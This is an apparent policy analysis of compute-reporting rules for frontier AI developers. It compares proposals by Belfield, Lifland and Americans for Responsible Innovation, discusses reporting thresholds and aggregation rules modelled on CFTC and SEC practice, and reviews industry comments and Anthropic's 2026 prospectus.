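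There is also some support for making part of this information public. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are driving research inside the labs. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that frontier companies publish information on trends and risks in automated research, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how these companies manage those risks.

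| Purpose | Least data required | Precision | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning before a large run | Developer, expected start and end dates, expected training compute | Compute to one significant figure; dates to the week | Once before each run, and again if the dates slip |
| Enforcing a threshold | Actual training compute and the counting method | Two significant figures near the threshold, one elsewhere | Once per run, on crossing the threshold or finishing |
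| Finding unreported capacity | Chips by type and site, with owner and tenant | Exact counts | Quarterly |
| Protecting sites and weights | Sites that hold the weights, and their security measures | Exact location; rough size | On any change, with a yearly check |
| Responding to an incident | Clusters that run each model, their operators, and an emergency contact | Exact | Developer keeps it current; regulator reads it when necessary |
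| Tracking automated AI research | Total compute, its split among uses, and the share that AI systems use for autonomous research | Shares to the nearest few percentage points | Quarterly, with prompt notice of large changes |

The precision figures are judgements, and a regulator should revisit them as holdings grow. Only the search for unreported capacity requires an exact count of every chip. A government that did not expect firms to hide compute could drop that row and run a much less demanding system, but it would have to rely on each developer's own account of its largest runs.

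The table also leaves out a lot of information that researchers have proposed collecting. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers describe the architecture, data, training objectives and training techniques of current and upcoming runs. Experts could use these details to assess a model, but none of the six purposes requires them, and developers guard them closely. EU authorities may request only what is strictly necessary, so a regulator there would need to name another purpose before asking for them.

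### Belfield's eight kinds of information

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, as appropriate, and to be open about how they did it. They could withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, but they would share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) works out what this promise could mean in practice and lists eight kinds of information a company could share before a frontier training run.

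| Information | Purposes it serves |
|---|---|
| Expected start and end dates | Warning |
| Expected training compute | Warning; enforcing a threshold |
| Description of the training data, including any biological sequences | None directly, though it helps experts judge a model's risks |
| Expected capability, and whether it approaches a risk threshold | Warning |
| How the company will monitor progress and risks during training | Incident response, in part |
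| Location, ownership, energy source and computing power of the clusters | Protecting sites; incident response; finding unreported capacity, in part |
| Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | Protecting sites and weights |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and how much time | Warning |

The list is strongest on early warning, which half of its items provide. Belfield notes that testers can plan their work if they know when training will end, and that governments could use the time before then to prepare cyber defences or public services. The item on testers is particularly useful. If a company plans to give outside evaluators one week with a model, a regulator that knows this before training starts can still press for more time.

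Belfield also wants regulators to compare the answers with one another. Training time, compute and dataset size should be in rough proportion, and together they give some indication of how capable the model will be. For example, a developer might plan to use 10^26 FLOP over 60 days of training on a cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in that time. A regulator would have good reason to ask whether the developer has allowed for long interruptions or its compute figure is too low.

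Because the list covers one training run at a time, it does little to help regulators find secret clusters or track how much research AI systems are doing. A company has to describe the clusters it will use for that run, but it would leave out a secret one. The list also includes nothing about research by AI systems, most of which happens in the experiments between large runs. Regulators need regular reports on the whole company to fill both gaps.

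Belfield expects the burden to be small because companies already hold all of this information. That is convincing for dates, sites and compute, but expected capability is a forecast, and Belfield accepts that training can produce surprises. A regulator should therefore not penalise a company for a forecast that turns out wrong, or companies will learn to make vague ones.

The two proposals differ on who should see the details of upcoming runs. Kolt and colleagues would give them only to governments, while other developers and independent experts would receive information on risks, harms and safeguards. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed reports of their own. Belfield sees substantial public benefits in releasing the expected dates and compute of upcoming runs and would weigh these benefits against the commercial cost. Both proposals would give the details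 to the government, so a regulator can begin collecting them before deciding who else should see them.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Data on how companies allocate compute becomes more important if a government wants to slow AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes that frontier companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors verify the reports, ideally with government support. Its example categories are AI research and development, safety research and development, and external inference, which means running models for customers.

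The aim is what Lifland calls pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which companies develop AI of a given capability. One form of pacing would be to cap the share of compute that a company may use for AI research at, say, 10%. To enforce the cap, an auditor would need data on how the company allocates its compute. Lifland goes further and claims that nearly every pacing rule needs such data, including rules that never mention compute.

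A law that only requires certain safeguards still has to provide for companies that have not installed them. Lifland thinks this must involve a limit on the inputs to research, such as a ban on large training runs until the safeguards are in place. A company could evade almost any such limit by misleading auditors about what the chips they monitor are doing, or by doing the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about. The auditors therefore have to confirm both the reported use of the known chips and the absence of hidden ones.

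Lifland applies this to a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model internally. Auditors would have to check that none of the company's internal work runs on the model, and that the company is not getting the same help by having a publicly released model, its own or a competitor's, do the research. To do this, they would need to distinguish internal from external work across all of the company's compute.

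If rules delayed only training runs, researchers would keep improving their algorithms during the delay, and the unused improvements would accumulate in what Lifland calls a software overhang. Progress could then come in a sudden burst when training resumed, and before that the improvements could spread or China could steal them. Slowing software work means limiting experiments, and auditors can verify the limit only if they know how much compute goes to experiments.

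#### How well the argument holds

The argument about hidden chips is strong. If auditors could not account for 5% of a chip holding the size of OpenAI's, the missing chips could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month, so a rule requiring approval for every run above that size would be easy to evade. Any limit on how companies use their compute will have this problem, so nearly all of them need a reliable inventory of chips.

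The case for a full breakdown by use is weaker. To enforce the approval rule, auditors need to know whether any large workload is an unapproved training run, but not how the company divides the rest of its compute between safety research and other research. Lifland allows that enforcement may not require the breakdown, but argues that it would still be highly desirable because of the software overhang. The argument for the breakdown therefore depends on wanting to slow research in general, which is a much more contested aim than requiring approval for large runs.

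The claim that every rule must eventually limit inputs is also debatable. California can fine a developer for violating its own published safety framework, and a government could ban the sale of a model that lacks safeguards. Officials can see whether a model is on sale without counting chips. Lifland would probably reply that the company could still use the model internally. If the danger arises during internal use, a ban on sales would come too late, and Americans for Responsible Innovation maintains that there is already evidence of models reaching dangerous capability thresholds inside companies before public release.

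The hardest line to draw in practice may be between AI research and safety research. Kolt and colleagues note that an advanced alignment technique, which gets a model to behave as intended, is both a safeguard and part of what makes the model capable. If a cap on research compute exempted safety work, a company would have an incentive to label such work as safety. Under a 10% cap, relabelling another 5% of its compute would let it do 50% more research than the cap allows. Chan and colleagues say that systems for classifying compute use still have to be developed. A regulator could begin with the easier division between serving customers and everything else, and add finer categories once auditors have shown that they can apply them consistently.

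Lifland would like the allocations to be public but writes that this "isn't as necessary". Auditors can enforce a limit with figures that nobody else sees, so the essential parts are the verification and the breakdown. Publication is meant to help turn reporting into actual pacing, presumably because people could demand change more effectively if they saw how little of its compute a company devoted to safety. A tiered regime suits these two uses well, since auditors need detailed figures promptly, while a public debate could rely on rounded ones released some months later.

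### The Americans for Responsible Innovation blueprint

In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes collecting fewer figures than Lifland does, but specifies more fully who would file them and when. Developers would report on the automation of their AI research if they have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

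The group singles out automation because it could accelerate every other risk and outpace the government's cycle of setting and reviewing safety standards. Human oversight also tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting is easier to establish early. Finally, experts disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will produce runaway progress or stall, and companies hold most of the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

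The timetable follows the rules for American public companies, which file quarterly reports and prompt notices of important events with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter and notify the government within four business days of discovering a material change in the automation of its research. The government would publish an annual report that combined the information from all developers. These are the main metrics:

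- the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, in each of four categories of research activity;
- the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined;
- the state of human oversight, including whether people can and do intervene before others build on an AI system's work, whether the volume and speed of that work allow a proper review, whether supervisors have the information and resources to verify safety, and whether people keep material control over autonomous decisions;
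- the developer's own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that the AI work replaces, as a supplement only;
- in a notice of material change, measures of the gain in automation and any steps that it triggered under the developer's safety framework.

The blueprint names only one of the four categories, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. Only this category requires public summaries, because the group considers it less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the others. The regulator would write the subcategories and measurement rules. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in late October, described the group's framework as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, Jay Clayton's task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

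Putting compute shares ahead of estimated hours is sensible because an auditor can compare a share with the logs of the machines that did the work, while an estimate of how many hours a human would have taken depends on who makes it. But a share can stay constant while the amount of work grows. If a developer's holding rises from 500,000 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents and it uses 20% of them for autonomous research throughout, the compute for that research triples from 100,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents, while the reported share stays at 20%. The blueprint's metrics do not include total compute, and adding that one number would solve the problem.

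The four-day notice also needs a clearer trigger. The blueprint doesn't define "material", and the four days start when the developer discovers the change, so a developer that rarely measures automation will discover changes late. A regulator could require monthly measurement and set a threshold for "material", such as a rise of ten percentage points since the last quarterly report. Without the notice, a jump just after one report could go unreported for three months.

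The rules on honesty are well designed. A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for correcting its own mistakes in good faith or for a truthful disclosure alone. If reporting a high level of automation could itself lead to a fine, developers would be tempted to classify less of their work as autonomous.

### Is compute the right trigger?

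Even supporters of compute reporting, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, accept that better algorithms make training compute a less reliable guide to capability. Chan and colleagues propose measuring this algorithmic progress by how much the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. If efficiency doubled every year, to take an illustrative rate, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model three years later with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, far below a threshold set at 10^26.

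A single threshold can't both keep covering models of a fixed capability and keep the regulator's attention on the few most advanced developers. The first requires lowering it as efficiency improves, and the second requires raising it as the largest runs grow. Lowering it makes sense if the concern is a specific ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, but the rule will eventually cover more developers than a regulator can supervise. Raising it makes sense if the concern is abilities that no earlier model had. Americans for Responsible Innovation favors raising it to keep pace with the largest runs, with regular reviews, and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

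Another objection is that developers can make a system more capable after training it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) points out that frontier systems get their capabilities from a combination of the underlying model, compute and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The group therefore recommends that the government review developers rather than individual models. The amounts of compute involved can be very large. At the same precision and utilisation as before, 200,000 H100s running existing models for a year would perform

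200,000 × 0.4 × (0.99 × 10^15) × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP,

or 25 times the size of a 10^26 FLOP training run. A rule that covered only training would miss all of it. This is a good argument for collecting data on holdings and allocation as well as training runs, but not much of an argument against collecting compute data.

The most serious objection is that compute correlates only weakly with danger, as the drug-discovery system that produced toxic candidates illustrates. The drafters of the 2023 executive order seem to have recognised that a training run of a given size can be routine in one field and alarming in another. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data.

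Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold is only a first filter. Belfield describes it as a proxy that triggers additional scrutiny. Tax authorities similarly audit large companies more often than small ones, without treating size as evidence of fraud. The consequences of error also favour a simple trigger. A harmless developer that crosses the threshold has to spend perhaps a few hundred hours a year on forms, judging by the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate, whereas a dangerous developer's models might go unexamined if it falls outside the rule.

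The reply is persuasive as long as crossing the threshold leads only to questions. It doesn't justify a hard limit on compute, such as the cap on AI research that Lifland favours or the limits on inputs that the SAFE AI Act draft would permit. If compute is only weakly correlated with danger, a limit restricts some harmless work and leaves some dangerous work alone. Supporters of a cap need to argue instead that compute determines how fast research can go. That is plausible, and Chan and colleagues say compute bottlenecks could dampen the acceleration from automated research, but they are uncertain how large the effect would be.

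The reply also doesn't help with dangerous models that use little compute. A lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data would catch some of them. For the rest, a regulator would have to depend on incident reports, whistleblowers and tests of the models.

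## Deciding who reports and at what size

A legislature that bases disclosure requirements on compute has to decide what to measure. It could set the threshold by the size of a training run, the size of a single cluster, a firm's total compute, or its spending on training. The choice matters most for firms that rent chips to or from others and for firms with many sites.

### Four triggers

The table applies an example of each trigger to five invented firms. The holding threshold is 50,000 H100-equivalents because, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, that many chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

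| Firm | Run above 10^26 FLOP | Cluster above 10^20 operations per second (16-bit) | Holding above 50,000 H100-equivalents | Over $100 million a year on training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company with one site of 250,000 chips, trains nothing | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cloud company with twenty unconnected sites of 40,000 chips, trains nothing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Developer that rents a cluster of 150,000 chips and trains one model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Only if renting counts | Yes | Yes |
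| Firm that runs finished models on 200,000 rented chips at ten sites | No | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory that trains a biology model on 2,000 chips | No | No | No | No |

A training-run trigger covers developers, whom a regulator most wants to question, wherever their chips are, but it misses cloud companies and anyone who only runs finished models. A cluster trigger is easier to check from outside, because a large site is visible, but it can miss most of a large firm's chips. For example, Epoch AI credits CoreWeave with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity. That is roughly 780,000 H100-equivalents at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI. Across CoreWeave's 49 data centres, the average is about 16,000 per site, far below either reading of the Commerce threshold. Some sites are much larger than average, and Denton alone would have required a notice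 under the Commerce proposal, but that notice would not have covered the smaller sites.

Distributed training weakens the cluster trigger further. Scher and Thiergart give the example of one run spread over 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a cluster "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if the chips are in many locations. In practice, that definition is close to a holding trigger.

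Spending is easy to audit from invoices, but the same compute costs different firms different amounts. Google designs its own chips and probably pays less for a given run than a start-up renting chips from a cloud provider. A spending rule therefore needs a standard price, like the cloud price in H.R. 9917, which in effect makes it a compute rule.

The holding trigger has the fewest gaps and is well suited to finding unreported capacity. But it is a poor guide to what a firm is doing, so a regulator should pair it with a training-run trigger. Neither trigger would catch the biology laboratory. Specialised models like the laboratory's need separate treatment under any compute rule.

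### How low to set the floor

Proposals differ widely in the size at which reporting or licensing would begin. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would require a licence above 10^18 operations per second. About 1,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision, drawing about one megawatt. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, sets its lowest threshold at 10^17 operations per second, a tenth of Aguirre's.

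*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the lowest threshold. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location, chip types, quantities and network connections, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

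This floor is about 6,000 times lower than the Commerce Department's, but each is roughly the number of chips that could complete a run of reportable size in a week or two. At peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week for 10^22 FLOP, and 101,000 H100s need about 12 days for 10^26. Most of the gap between the floors comes from disagreement over which runs matter, so a designer should settle that first and derive the chip floor from it.

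#### Roughly how many firms would file

The best available data allow only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million trace to identified owners, mainly Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and xAI, and another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

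Suppose that each of the six large owners files, and that the other owners above a given floor hold ten times the floor on average. Treating every chip as one H100 and leaving out China, the number of filers is about

6 + 3,360,000 ÷ (10 × floor).

| Floor | H100s at 16-bit precision | Approximate number of owners |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce cluster threshold | 101,000 | 10 |
| Example holding threshold | 50,000 | 13 |
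| *Keep the Future Human* | 1,000 | 340 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 100 | 3,400 |
| Draft superintelligence treaty | 16 | 21,000 |

The multiple of ten is a guess. If the average were three times the floor, the last three counts would more than triple. The top two rows are more reliable because the large owners dominate them, although developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would add a few to the counts. Under the draft treaty, governments would report to an international body, but they would first have to collect the information from roughly 20,000 owners.

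A reporting floor based on buildings' power use would be much less efficient. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, so the number above one megawatt is between 1,325 and 30,000. Most of these do not do AI work. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data-centre power went to other computing.

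Training-run thresholds produce shorter lists. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Too few developers publish compute figures to reliably count the models above 10^26 FLOP, but estimates of developers' computing capacity give a minimum number of firms that could train one. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Anthropic used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, Meta's frontier lab 996,000 and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI and Google DeepMind bring the total to five developers, each with at least 12 times the compute needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in two months.

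There is a good case for registering more firms than must file full reports. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building security hardware into AI chips so that their owners can prove how they have used them. Older chips without it would go on a register. Aarne and Petrie argue that the register's threshold could be comparatively low, because a register is cheap to keep and would make later oversight much easier if smaller holdings proved dangerous. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards.

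Their argument supports a short annual return, but not detailed quarterly filings. A regulator could ask for a one-page registration at 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, and full filings at 50,000. About 40 owners would register, by the same rough formula.

### Whose report counts

The Commerce proposal covered anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a large cluster, but it did not define possession. CoreWeave clearly possesses the chips at Denton, but it is unclear whether a customer with exclusive use of them also does. The proposal defined a company to include a university or any other organised group, but it had no rule for adding up the clusters of a parent and its subsidiaries.

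Epoch AI avoids double counting in its ownership estimates by attributing rented chips to the cloud company. This works for measuring the industry, but it would be a bad filing rule because OpenAI and Anthropic would report almost none of the roughly 2.9 million H100-equivalents they were using between them at the end of 2025. If chips were attributed only to their users, cloud companies would not have to report capacity they had yet to rent out.

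The solution is for every firm to report its chips in three separate amounts: those it owns, those it rents from others, and those it rents out. Then

compute available to the firm = owned + rented in − rented out.

Suppose a chip owner rents 100,000 H100s to a cloud company, which keeps 20,000 for its own products and rents 80,000 to a developer.

| Firm | Owned | Rented in | Rented out | Available to the firm |
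|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 0 | 100,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Developer | 0 | 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 180,000 | 180,000 | 100,000 |

Each firm's holding is the sum of its first two columns, so all three are above 50,000 and must file. For an industry total, the regulator should add up the first column or the last, because adding the holdings would give 280,000 chips, nearly three times the real number. If every party files, the two middle columns must match, and a mismatch shows which contract to ask about. The company that runs the building has no right to use the chips and files nothing, but the owner should name it as the site's operator.

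Some suppliers will be too small to file, or will be abroad. The developer's own report covers these suppliers, as long as it names each one and states how much computing power the developer rents from it.

The rule also needs to specify when a chip starts to count as part of a holding. Epoch AI notes that chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and that chips can take weeks or months to start running after delivery. Counting chips from when they arrive at a data centre, and listing those not yet running separately, would give the regulator some warning of new capacity.

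Large corporate groups should file as one company, with a separate line for the frontier lab. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power spans a wide range because it is unclear how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. Google could resolve that uncertainty from its own records.

### Combining holdings under common control

Some data centres have several owners. According to Epoch AI, outside investors or developers part-own some of xAI's sites and will part-own Meta's planned Hyperion site. The US futures market has a well-developed rule for a similar problem.

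The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities. To prevent traders from avoiding the limit by using several accounts, it requires them to combine their positions. Under the version of this requirement adopted in 2016, a trader must add together the positions in every account whose trading it controls or in which it has an ownership interest of 10% or more. People who trade together under an express or implied agreement count as one trader. Anyone with positions in several accounts or funds that follow substantially identical strategies must combine those too.

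An owner of 10% of a company generally has to count the company's whole position, not a tenth of it. This would be harsh on passive investors, so the rule exempts owners who are independent of the company. Neither side may know the other's trading decisions. They must use separately developed trading systems, have written procedures that keep information from passing between them, and share no staff who control trades. Their risk-management systems must not share trades or strategies. The owner claims the exemption by filing a notice.

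For compute, the equivalent of controlling an account is being able to decide what the chips do. A translated rule might read:

- A firm counts the chips of every subsidiary it controls as part of its own holding.
- A firm with 10% or more of another company counts that company's chips as well, unless it certifies that it neither directs nor sees the company's workloads and shares no staff who schedule them.
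- Firms that agree to train a model together count as one firm for that run.

The exemption would matter from the first day. In October 2025 Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%. Without the exemption, Microsoft would have to count all of OpenAI's compute as its own, including chips that OpenAI rents from Microsoft's competitors. To qualify, Microsoft would have to show that its investment and its role as OpenAI's cloud supplier give it no say over OpenAI's runs. If it couldn't, the regulator would want to know that anyway. A pension fund with 30% of a data-centre investment vehicle could claim the exemption with a single page.

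The 10% figure has no special meaning for AI. But counting too broadly does less harm here than in futures, because it only leads to a filing, while a combined futures position can put a trader over a legal limit. A regulator can therefore start with 10% and raise it if the certificates prove useless. Combining holdings also removes most of the benefit of dividing them, so the regulator does not have to judge why a firm divided its chips.

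### Following one customer across several clouds

Aggregation depends on firms adding up their own holdings honestly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, has a way to check such sums independently. Its large-trader rule, adopted in 2011, requires registration from anyone who directs trades in listed shares totaling $20 million or two million shares in a day, or $200 million or 20 million shares in a month.

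The trader files a form, normally within ten days, and the SEC issues an identification number. The trader gives the number to every broker it uses and tells each one which accounts the number covers. Brokers keep the number with their records of the trader's transactions, and must have those records ready for the SEC by the morning after a trade. The SEC can therefore reconstruct a trader's activity across all its brokers, even when no single broker sees all of it. Brokers also have to watch for customers who look like large traders but have not identified themselves. A parent company can register for its whole group, and nobody may split accounts to avoid registering. The forms and numbers are not public.

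Cloud companies are in much the same position as brokers. OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and each knows only its own contract. In a compute version, a firm above the threshold would register once, receive a number, and give it to all its suppliers, which would attach it to their usage records. If a developer had 25,000 H100s at each of three clouds, no supplier would see a holding above 50,000, but the regulator could add up the records and find 75,000.

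When a cloud company rents chips from CoreWeave and rents them out to a developer, CoreWeave should record the cloud company's number, and the cloud company should record the developer's. The regulator can then trace the chips to the developer without CoreWeave learning who the developer is.

The SEC's use of two time periods is worth copying too. A developer could rent 200,000 H100s for 15 days, complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, and hold no chips at the end of the quarter. A second test based on use would catch it. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, such a run takes

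10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million H100-hours,

so a firm could have to register if it used that much in any quarter, from all suppliers combined. A cloud company can measure this from its invoices without knowing what the customer was training. Foreign clouds may refuse to use the numbers, which is another reason to keep the developer's own filing.

### Keeping the threshold up to date

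Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's entire compute at the end of 2023 was about 103,000 H100-equivalents, almost exactly the Commerce threshold for one cluster if that threshold is read as counting 16-bit operations. Two years later, OpenAI's compute was 17 times larger. According to Ansari, the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that rate, if a threshold were set at the size of today's largest runs, the largest runs would be ten times that size in about 20 months.

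A threshold in dollars goes out of date only slightly more slowly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while frontier runs grow about fourfold. But algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given capability, by a factor of about three each year according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a model that now takes 50,000 H100s would take about 1,900 in three years, below even the registration floor of 10,000. The methods below are therefore meant to keep up with the largest firms rather than with a fixed capability.

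**Indexing** changes the threshold by a formula. For example, a threshold of 3% of the largest developer's compute would be about 52,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's end-2025 estimate for OpenAI. If OpenAI's compute quadrupled again, the threshold would rise to about 209,000 and no longer cover a firm with 150,000 chips, which could still complete a 10^26 run in under three weeks. If filings are confidential, the formula also leaks information, because anyone who knows the threshold and the percentage can work out how much compute the largest developer uses. A fixed annual increase written into the law avoids the leak and lets firms plan.

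**Periodic review** relies on judgement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes 10^26 FLOP as a threshold that governments intend to raise so that it covers only a few systems. In the Federal Register notice, Commerce likewise said it would update its thresholds, which might limit the number of new filers, but the order behind the notice lasted less than 15 months. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to renegotiate thresholds continually. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A domestic regulator could have a similar power, subject to the legislature's approval. Reviewers can respond to evidence that a formula leaves out, but firms will lobby at every review, and a busy agency may let the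 review date pass.

**A fixed number of filers**, such as the 20 largest holders, keeps the regulator's workload steady however fast the industry grows. But a firm can't tell whether it is in the top 20 without knowing its rivals' holdings, so the regulator has to rank firms from a wider register and notify those that qualify. A fixed number also leaves out the 21st-largest firm, even if it has a million chips.

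The most workable arrangement is probably to raise the threshold for full filings on a schedule that the regulator can stop. The threshold could double every January from 50,000, unless the regulator published a reason to hold it, while the registration floor stayed at 10,000. If fewer than ten firms or more than 40 had to file in full, the regulator would have to review the threshold that year. Firms that fell below the rising threshold would remain on the register, so the regulator could require full filings from them again without having to find them.

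## Weighing the commercial and security concerns of firms

In 2024, firms' comments to the US government on compute reporting mostly concerned how often they would have to file and how safely officials would store the answers. They said much less about how damaging a leak of any particular item would be, which varies a lot from item to item. The end date of a training run is worth little to a rival once the model is out, but a building's security plan stays useful to an attacker for as long as the building is in use.

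### What the trade bodies told Commerce

Three trade bodies commented on the Commerce Department's proposed rule on 11 October 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) wanted one or two reports a year instead of four, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only one. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions.

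All three thought the department's burden estimate, about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, was too low. The Chamber, which gave the fullest explanation, said a report would need input from lawyers, the business staff who forecast customers' compute needs, and the teams that run the computing infrastructure and build and test the models. None gave its own figure. If the real burden were five times the department's estimate, it would be about 1,670 hours a year, a little less than one full-time employee's hours, or $330,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. SIIA worried about start-ups, but a start-up that can afford a run of 10^26 FLOP can also afford the reporting, because the run takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $175 million at $2.50 an hour.

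Annual reports would let even more runs start and finish before the regulator heard of them, so firms would also have to give notice whenever they decided to train. With that notice, the routine reports could be very short. CCIA sensibly suggested that a firm that has already described a model or cluster, and has nothing new to add, should only have to confirm that the model or cluster is still operating. The Chamber similarly asked whether a firm would have to report the same cluster every quarter. Four brief confirmations a year could easily take less work than two full reports.

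The complaints about storage were more specific and harder to dismiss. The department had proposed that firms submit their answers by email. SIIA pointed out that if a firm emails an encrypted file and then the password, anyone who breaks into the inbox gets both. It wanted the data kept in an isolated system with strict access controls, possibly modelled on a portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CCIA and the Chamber also asked the department to explicitly exempt the data from freedom-of-information requests, and SIIA asked it to clarify whether the data would be exempt.

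SIIA wanted the department to collect only records narrowly tailored to national defence, and CCIA wanted it to follow data-minimisation standards. Surprisingly, neither trade body asked for limits on how other agencies could use the filings. A firm might reasonably fear that a chip count it supplied for security purposes would be used in an antitrust case or a government contract negotiation. A statute can deal with this by listing the permitted uses.

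SIIA's comments also suggest that the department's January 2024 survey asked about benchmarks, outside evaluators and pauses in development, since SIIA wanted changes to questions on those topics. These topics all concern models, so the questions firms found awkward may have had little to do with their chips.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the trigger. Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* warned that compute thresholds could miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The first concern is right, as the small biology models show. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably wouldn't burden many open-source projects, since few can spend $175 million on a run.

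### How companies have behaved since

Developers have since taken different positions on disclosure. xAI has been the most hostile. When it sued California in December 2025 over a law on training data, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with the same law, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from a group that supports the law. OpenAI has also published its power capacity for three successive years without a legal duty to do so.

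In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company accepts internal evaluators on its own initiative, but wants any wider measures to slow AI development to apply across the industry. The same reasoning applies to disclosure. A developer that publishes its figures alone gives its competitors information and gets none in return, but if all developers publish together, each also learns about the others. A mandatory rule should therefore do less competitive harm than voluntary disclosure of the same facts.

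### What Anthropic's prospectus gave away

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus that a company must release before selling shares to the public, using the SEC's Form S-1. It amended the filing on 2 and 10 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The filing gave investors an unusually detailed account of a frontier developer's spending on compute, but not of the compute itself.

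Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that at most 27% of this went to serving customers, and at least 66% to training, research and internal use. The IPO filing lists Anthropic's large suppliers, with the value and length of each contract and the conditions for ending it. It names four chip families, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, but does not give the share of each or any figure in gigawatts.

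| Fact about Anthropic | What the prospectus gives | What is public elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 | – |
| Split by use | Enough to estimate the share for serving customers | – |
| Suppliers | Names, contract values and exit terms | Some suppliers' own filings |
| Chip types | Four families, with no split | Partial information from supplier deals |
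| Power capacity | No figure | 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, in a Broadcom filing |
| Stock of chips | No split by type | Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 |

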